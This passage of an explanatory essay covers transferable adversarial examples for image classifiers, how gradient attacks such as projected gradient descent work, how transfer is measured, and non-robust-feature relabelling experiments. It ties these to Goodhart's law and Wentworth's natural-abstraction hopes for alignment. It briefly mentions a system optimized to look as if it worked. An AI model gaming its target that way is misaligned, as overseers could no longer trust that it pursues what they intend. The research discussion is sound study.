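# Transferable adversarial examples as evidence that features shared across models can be non-robust

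## Adversarial examples, learned features and the hope placed in shared concepts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer although people still see the original. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly and altered them too faintly for anyone to notice. AlexNet then labelled every one "ostrich". They also found that such pictures often transfer, meaning that they fool other networks too, even ones trained on different data.

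The transfer of adversarial examples between separate networks suggests that the networks have learned something in common. This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because some alignment researchers put their hope in concepts that many models share.

### How a gradient attack works

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The network passes the list through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions, and produces one score for each possible label. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The network's prediction is the label with the highest score.

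A feature is a function that maps an input to a number the network uses to make predictions. It can be the activation of one neuron, a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, or the final score for "dog". To find out what features track, Szegedy and colleagues ran pictures from outside the training set through a network and picked out the ones that produced the highest activation for each feature. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron all had a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another had a diagonal straight stroke. The top pictures for random weighted sums of neurons formed groups that looked just as coherent. The features therefore seemed, on ordinary pictures, to track properties that a person can recognize.

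Training relies on a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network with weights θ gives picture x a high probability of having its correct label y. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker does something very similar, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture moves. The gradient of the loss with respect to x has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker follows it uphill:

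$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the change to the picture and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 0.03 lets every value change by up to 0.03 in either direction. The budget can also be measured with other norms, such as the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary length of δ. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

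The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, which takes small steps and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that brings the picture back within the budget. The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The example below uses four pixel values, a budget of 0.03, a step size of 0.02 and invented gradients. It starts after the attack has taken one step.

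| Pixel | Original | Now | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.90 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Pixels 1, 2 and 4 overshoot the budget, so the projection brings them back to its edge. Pixel 3 went up in the previous step and now comes down, because the gradient of a nonlinear network changes from point to point. This is why many small steps usually work better than one large step.

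*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why changes as small as 0.03 can matter. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. This rise grows with n even if the limit on each value's change stays the same. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.004 (about 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record), the score rises by about 6, enough to turn odds of 20 to 1 against a label into odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.015 if all the weights have size 0.01.

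Experiments bear the contrast out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right; adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread brought it to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues took a one-layer model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error and drove its error to 99% with a single gradient-sign step at ε = 0.25. The pattern that they added had, to a human eye, nothing to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. (MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size.)

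Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the optimization problem in the form that is now usual. They restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and reached almost the same loss every time, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for testing defences. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack throughout training and trained networks on the worst pictures it could find. A network trained this way is called a robust model, though in their experiments the resistance was partial. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their robust model had 87.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.8%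 under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks right on naturally occurring data but fails elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues made the milder claim that the models were not learning the underlying concepts "in a robust manner". A failed prediction alone does not show whether a network lacks the concept of a dog altogether or has something like it that breaks easily. One later account holds that the networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

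### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law has since become the general name for what happens when people optimize a measure in place of the thing they care about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a simple model:

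$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a measure M equals the goal G plus noise, and someone keeps only the cases where M is above a threshold. A case can pass the threshold because G is high or because the noise is, so selecting on M selects for both. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a case with M = 4 has, on average, G = 2 and noise of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

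It is also the mildest form, since raising M still raises G, but by less. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as correctable with Bayesian statistics, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how much worse things get depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. If very large errors are rare but still much more common than very large values of the goal, the cases with the highest scores will mostly be large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm.

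Both results concern a relationship that stays the same as selection gets stronger. In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* calls this harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In one of the causal forms, someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

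For an image classifier, let G be whether the picture shows a dog and M the network's score for "dog". Someone who sorts a large pile of ordinary photographs by score and keeps the top few will probably get dogs, much as Szegedy and colleagues got digits with round strokes. A gradient attack on a photograph of a car raises the same score without making a dog appear. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this looks most like changing the grades, since the attacker sets the measure without changing the goal. It also has much in common with the extremal form, although the picture is unusual and the score need not be. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture hardly ever finds, though optimization finds them easily.

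A spurious input is one that scores high on a feature but lacks the property that the feature tracks on ordinary data. Adversarial examples are the most familiar kind, but the definition doesn't require a small change. Someone could also start from random noise and raise the score with no limit on how much the input changes.

### Natural abstractions and "Alignment By Default"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for several years that many of the concepts people use are not arbitrary. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), has three parts.

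The first claim, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car". The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two as empirical claims and hopes to establish much of the third by proving theorems.

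Different systems can be expected to converge because they have to predict similar things with limited capacity. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work by other researchers, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal for escape and would matter for many other purposes.

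Similar ideas are also discussed outside the alignment field. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the dispute over the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put forward in 2024. One of them, Minyoung Huh, gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to eleven language models, then compared which items each model represented as close together. The more capable the models were, the more closely the vision models agreed with the language models. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that those pictures and captions contained much the same information by design, unlike most data in the world.

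In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth had drawn a practical hope for alignment from convergence. He noted that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nobody could easily point to the trees in it. Neural networks trained only to predict their data, however, often have a single neuron, or a simple direction among a few neurons, that responds to trees. He explained this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thought the same might hold for human values, and put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of them, meaning a simple way to locate them within the model. The hard part of alignment would then be to point an AI at the values already embedded in the model, for example by making them the target of optimization.

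To point a system at the concept of human values, Wentworth imagined a second stage of training on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy for what people value, so he named Goodhart's law as the difficulty. But if the second system has access to the first one's concepts, and the data are noisy enough, its easiest way to score well might be to use the existing concept of human values rather than model the flawed process that produced the data. The data would have to be accurate enough to pick out the concept but too noisy to reveal the flaws in that process, and Wentworth conceded that it might be impossible to meet both conditions. He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the simple embedding, and the whole path about 10%. The failure he most expected was a system optimized to look as if it worked.

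He later narrowed the claim in the discussion of the essay, writing that he was confident only about the inputs to human values, such as the trees, cars and other people that humans care about. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which differ a lot between cultures. This change does not affect his argument, in the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so that none lies arbitrarily close to another and a rough pointer is enough to pick one out. That would explain how people learn a new word from a handful of examples.

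A commenter there cited adversarial perturbations as a sign that deep networks have different built-in tendencies from human perception. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* shared much of its outlook, but included ways to detect when a concept breaks down outside the data it came from in a list of remaining work.

When an AI is given a concept as its target, some process will search, perhaps very hard, for whatever raises the corresponding feature. If many models, built and trained separately, have all learned that feature, their convergence may mark the concept as natural. Does it also make the concept safe to optimize?

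## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

Transfer can be evidence that two networks have learned the same feature. The strength of that evidence depends on which mistake the second network makes and how much the two networks had in common to begin with.

The attacker optimizes a picture against a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then tests it on a held-out model, which was trained independently and not used in the optimization. The transfer rate is the share of such pictures that the held-out model misclassifies.

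### Three meanings of "fooled"

An adversarial example transfers in the weakest sense, called untargeted transfer, when the held-out model gives it any wrong label. A stricter test requires the held-out model to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "same mistake" and any other error a "different mistake". In targeted transfer, the held-out model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

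Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs of dogs so that networks with ten possible labels will classify them as "ostrich". The surrogate classifies 80 as "ostrich" and the other 20 as "goose". The held-out model's predictions, also invented, are as follows.

| Surrogate's answer | Pictures | Held-out: dog | Held-out: ostrich | Held-out: goose | Held-out: another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
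| Ostrich | 80 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 46 |
| Goose | 20 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 5 | 11 | 54 |

The held-out model misclassifies 70 of the 100 pictures, giving the same wrong label as the surrogate on 9 and the attacker's target label on 5. Someone could truthfully report the attack's success rate as 70% or 5%, depending on whether success means any error or only the target label.

The 70% error rate is weak evidence of common features, because anything that damages a picture can cause errors. Heavy blur would make both networks fail without adding anything ostrich-like. An error count can't distinguish this kind of damage from a perturbation that suppresses a dog feature both networks rely on. But if the held-out model labels the pictures "ostrich" far more often than chance would predict, the perturbation must contain something that raises the ostrich score in both networks.

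If the 70 errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 8 would be "ostrich" by chance, so the 5 in the table are no sign of a shared ostrich feature. Real errors aren't spread evenly, though. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog". Two networks with the same default answer would often agree on damaged pictures, whatever the attack had added to them. A fair baseline is how often the held-out model gives the target label to pictures that the attacker pushed towards a different label.

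### Early measurements

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They made adversarial versions of the test digits using a network trained on the first half, then tested them on a network of the same design trained on the second. They also tried larger perturbations, as well as random noise of both the original and the larger size.

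| Change to the digits | Size (standard deviation) | Errors by the other half's network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, as made | 0.062 | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, enlarged | 0.1 | 43% |

Adversarial perturbations again did more harm than noise of equal size. But they had been made just large enough to fool the surrogate, and at that size they barely transferred to the network trained on the other half of the data. They transferred better to a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half as the surrogate, where they produced an error rate of 26.2% at their original size and 98% when enlarged.

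Another of their experiments shows why the noise rows are useful. One target was a linear classifier so heavily constrained that it misclassified 21.2% of ordinary training digits. Adversarial examples made for another linear classifier raised its error rate by only 1.5 percentage points, to 22.7%, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 had the same effect.

Szegedy and colleagues counted only errors, while Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether models gave the same wrong label. They took pictures that a deep network had misclassified and showed them to two simpler models: a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near particular points in the input space. The softmax classifier gave the deep network's wrong label for 54.6% of the pictures, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Among only the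 pictures that each model also got wrong, the agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. These figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the pictures and the RBF network about 29%. The RBF network therefore classified most of the pictures correctly, but when it erred, it agreed with the deep network about five times as often as it would have if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

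Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier's weights stay much the same across different samples of the data, so a perturbation aligned with those weights can fool many models and push them towards the same label. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. They did not claim that this explains every shared mistake.

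Waseda and colleagues compared the labels that different models gave to the same adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images with ten labels each. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and this correlated with untargeted transfer. But the researchers also found that similar models sometimes made different mistakes, regardless of perturbation size. They attribute these to models using the same non-robust features differently. If that is right, two models can share a feature and still make different mistakes, because each can count the same pattern towards a different label.

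Targeted transfer looked much weaker at first. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all. That finding is out of date. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) obtained better targeted transfer from slightly robust surrogates, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports high rates from an ordinary surrogate. Its benchmark uses 1,000 pictures in the style of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. One method, L2T, transforms the picture before computing gradients. When L2T used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, seven other networks with standard training gave the attacker's label for between 41.5% and 93.6% of the pictures, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

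The gap in the invented table also appears in real results, though. In the same benchmark, a basic attack on several surrogates at once caused errors in four held-out networks 32% to 68% of the time. The targeted version made them output the chosen label at most 0.9% of the time.

### How separate are the two models?

Two networks may differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) included such a pair, two copies of the Inception v3 network. A feature that both copies learn might be specific to that architecture or data set. Training networks on separate samples rules out overfitting to particular pictures, but the two MNIST halves still came from one collection of digits and share any quirks it has. A feature doesn't depend on one architecture if a network with a different architecture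 also learns it.

Shared pretraining is easier to overlook. Developers often take a network that someone else trained on a large general data set and adapt it to their own task. Two models that start from the same pretrained weights can share a feature because both inherited it, which is not evidence that models trained separately would both learn it. The strongest evidence for that would come from models that were pretrained separately and trained on data from different sources. Researchers can also vary the training objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) did so and found poor transfer.

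Two models can be vulnerable to different adversarial examples. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate parts of the input. Both have adversarial examples, but those made specifically for one don't affect the other. The paper also constructs a data set on which two models receive the same inputs but are vulnerable to different perturbations, so fooling both requires adding the perturbations together.

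Adversarial examples for ordinary networks can also be made not to transfer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, optimized pictures to fool one network while another still classified them correctly. On ImageNet, ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 fooled it 99.9% of the time and a VGG-16 network 50.3% of the time. Adding the second network's loss to the objective with its sign reversed changed these rates to 99.6% and 0.6%. The attacker needed both networks' gradients, so the perturbation may partly have worked by reinforcing the correct label in the protected network. Even so, whether an adversarial example transfers depends on which perturbation the attack finds, and some perturbations within the same size limit fool the first network without transferring.

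*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) varied several kinds of independence between models together. The researchers trained 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated. There was one detector for each combination of six backbones (the main network design), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated pictures against every detector with a budget of 8/255, and tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

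Mamede and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attack methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise. To isolate one factor, they compared pairs that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other measured factors fixed. The table gives the resulting gain in transfer rate, in percentage points.

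| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad architecture family only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Both attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time, and their average transfer rates were 7.2% and 19.5%. A shared backbone or shared pretraining can therefore account for much of the observed transfer, and which matters more depends on how the attack searches for perturbations. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a common backbone produces similar local responses to the input, while common data lead different architectures to overlapping cues. A perturbation that has to survive rotation and noise can't depend on exact pixel positions, which may be why CW-EOT exploits more of the cues that come from the data. This is a guess, since Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients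 or internal features.

Some adversarial examples still transferred when the detectors had less in common. Mamede and colleagues excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or were trained on its full set of manipulated pictures. They counted a picture as a success if either attack, run on any remaining surrogate, produced a version that fooled the target. The average success rate was 64.5%. This figure is an upper bound on what an attacker could do and a poor estimate of how much two detectors share, because the counting rule allows 60 attempts per picture for a target trained on one kind of manipulation, and the surrogates could still share pretraining with the target.

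The task has another drawback for studying common features, because a manipulated picture has only one possible wrong label, "authentic". Any model that misclassifies the picture therefore makes the same error as the surrogate, which is also the error the attacker wanted. The study also trained each configuration only once, so it does not show how much a new seed would change the results.

### Features that people designed

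Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer to models that use hand-designed features. They trained four classical classifiers and a small neural network on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) of CIFAR-10 pictures, which record how strongly edges run in each direction within small cells of a picture. They then tested these models on adversarial pictures made using VGG-16. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. They conclude that vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems".

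The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on the same pictures that the classifiers had learned from, and some of the classifiers had largely memorized them. In one HOG configuration they also report cross-validated accuracy, meaning accuracy on clean pictures left out of training:

| Classifier | Clean, seen in training | Clean, left out of training | Adversarial, seen in training |
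|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |

For the first three classifiers, accuracy under attack is about what it would be on new pictures. The perturbation may only have stopped them from recognizing pictures they had memorized, and random noise of the same size might do that too. Hsain and colleagues don't describe a random-noise control. The linear classifier is better evidence because it had memorized almost nothing and still lost about a third of its accuracy. Even there, they counted errors without comparing the wrong labels, so the loss may come from disturbed edges rather than from a feature that pushes HOG and VGG-16 towards the same wrong answer.

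They also found that a single gradient-sign step did more harm to the HOG classifiers in every case than ten steps of projected gradient descent, and they present this as a reversal of the usual order for neural networks. Multi-step attacks do more harm on the surrogate, but on held-out networks, the one-step attack beat the basic multi-step one on all seven standardly trained targets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Long optimization against one model probably fits the attack to details that other models lack.

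### Budgets, baselines and model families

The benchmark follows common practice and allows a budget of 16/255, twice that of the deepfake study and four times the main budget of the HOG study. Rates under different budgets are not comparable, as the jump from 5.9% to 43% on MNIST shows. With a larger budget, an attack can also simply damage the image more, and a targeted attack can more easily draw faint but real traces of the target object. The held-out model's answer is then less of a mistake.

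Papers also differ in which pictures they count. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial picture that the target gets wrong, even if it would have gotten the clean version wrong too. Mamede and colleagues count only pictures that the target got right before the attack. If the target gets 10 of 100 clean pictures wrong and the attack makes it get 30 more wrong, the first method gives 40% and the second 33%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* keeps only pictures that fooled the surrogate, while *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet networks, also includes pictures that didn't.

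One robust model in the benchmark shows how much a model's errors on clean pictures can affect an attack's measured success rate. The basic multi-step attack has a measured success rate of 39.7% on this model. A much better attack, which raises the rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 84.7%, reaches only 43.6% on the robust model. This is most likely because the robust model gets well over a third of the clean pictures wrong and the attacks add little. In the targeted tests, where these errors hardly ever match the attacker's label, all but one of the attacks score 0.3% or less on it.

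The choice of models can also make transfer results misleading. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that examples from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Many of the newer networks produced examples that worked mainly within their own family. Wang and colleagues guard against this by testing four convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and four vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a common attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps averages 50% on the other three convolutional networks and 23% on the transformers. But all eight networks classify ImageNet photographs, so even high transfer across the whole set could come from regularities in that dataset.

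## Non-robust features and the relabelling experiments

Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same regularities, so a perturbation that alters one of those regularities could fool all the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that transfer can arise this way. On their account, the shared regularities are non-robust features, which people overlook but ordinary training picks up. Their main evidence comes from networks they trained on pictures with mostly wrong labels and then tested on ordinary pictures.

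### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. They shift and scale every feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

The expectation is an average over ordinary pictures and their labels. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the agreement is still at least γ after an attacker has changed every picture in the way that hurts this feature most:

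$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, such as all those within the budget ε, and the infimum is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second condition even at γ = 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. Because Δ(x) depends on the budget, a feature can be robust against one attacker and non-robust against a stronger one.

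A toy task adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a non-robust feature can arise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong coordinate, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and 20,000 weak coordinates. Given y, the weak coordinates are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

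The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But if a model averages 10,000 of them, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Now suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 and shifts each of the model's coordinates by −0.06y. Their mean moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the model is wrong 99.87% of the time. In terms of the definitions, after scaling each feature to variance 1:

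| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for the last column that applies to any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights a:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

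With an ℓ∞ budget, ‖a‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights, and ‖a‖<sub>Σ</sub> is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling. For the strong coordinate both are 1, so the attack shifts the scaled feature by 0.06. The average also has weights that sum to 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.0316, so the attack shifts it by 1.90 after scaling. Averaging makes the feature useful by cancelling the noise, but the attacker's changes don't cancel because they all push the average in the same direction.

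Goodfellow and colleagues used much the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes matter, but here the small signals carry real information about the label. Ordinary training favors them because their average is more accurate than the strong coordinate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under an attack of this size. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

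Real images may have a similar structure. Goh examined a set of linear features (the singular vectors of the data) for the frog and truck images in CIFAR-10. None was both useful and non-robust. But when he combined all the non-robust ones, giving each the sign of its slight correlation with the label, he got a useful non-robust feature.

### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features by making a CIFAR-10 training set in which almost nothing else could predict the labels.

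1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original pictures.
2. Choose a target label t for each training picture.
3. Perturb the picture by projected gradient descent so that the ResNet-50 classifies it as t. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, which for a picture of 3,072 values means a typical change of about 0.009 per value.
4. Replace the picture's correct label with t. A photograph that still looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
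5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, with no adversarial training.
6. Test it on untouched test pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas et al. chose the target labels in two ways. In random relabelling, every label is equally likely to be the target, whatever the picture shows. In fixed relabelling, each label moves one place along the list. With the usual order of the CIFAR-10 labels, every bird is labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". They also ran both versions on restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet's animal photographs sorted into nine groups.

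| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret, because its ten labels are equally common and guessing scores 10%. In restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so always predicting "dog" would score about 58% unless the researchers balanced the test set. But neither kind of relabelling should bias the new networks towards "dog", because random relabelling makes the nine labels equally common and fixed relabelling gives every dog some other label.

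*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why accuracy above chance counts in favour of non-robust features by considering what would happen if adversarial examples came only from flaws in the attacked network. Suppose the first ResNet-50 had learned to associate cats with an accidental pattern that has nothing to do with cats in new photographs. The attack would add that pattern to pictures with the target "cat", and the new network would learn it too. The pattern would be useless on untouched test pictures, so the new network would do no better than chance on them. Since it did do better than chance, the perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

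Fixed relabelling is the harder test because the visible objects predict the wrong labels. Under random relabelling, learning to recognize birds barely helps a network, since birds have all ten labels. Under fixed relabelling, every bird is labelled "cat", and a network could fit the training data perfectly by recognizing each object and answering with the next label on the list. It would then get every answer wrong on the real test. The new network could have learned from either the visible objects or the non-robust features, and it still got 43.7% right.

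Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often networks trained on the fixed relabelling followed the shifted rule on unmodified images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with perturbations made against a robust model, which mostly resists attacks within a budget of 0.5.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Answers with the correct label | Answers with the next label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
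| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The control shows that a network can readily learn from the visible objects, since the new network mostly learned the shifted rule when the perturbations contained no strong non-robust features. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new network learned much more from them than from the visible objects.

Fixed relabelling also avoids a weakness in the formal definition. Goh points out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such mixtures could not have produced the 43.7%, because the attack would have flipped only the useless part. The new network would then have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong label and performed poorly on the test set.

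The result doesn't seem to be limited to one test set or to deep networks. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, the networks reached 55% accuracy with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again found accuracy well above chance. Theorists now call the effect perturbation learning. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* derives it for networks with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training samples, even when the perturbation changes only a few pixels. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) prove a version for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough.

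### Leaked robust features

Some of the accuracy under random relabelling comes from robust features. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a robust feature f is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1, which is too little to change its sign. Random relabelling makes the correlation between f and the new labels zero. The attack then moves f by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, so the correlation becomes 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the correct sign, so a network can learn from it which pictures are really cats. If the relabelling instead swaps the two labels, the correlation after the attack is −0.9, and a network that learns from f will get the test pictures wrong.

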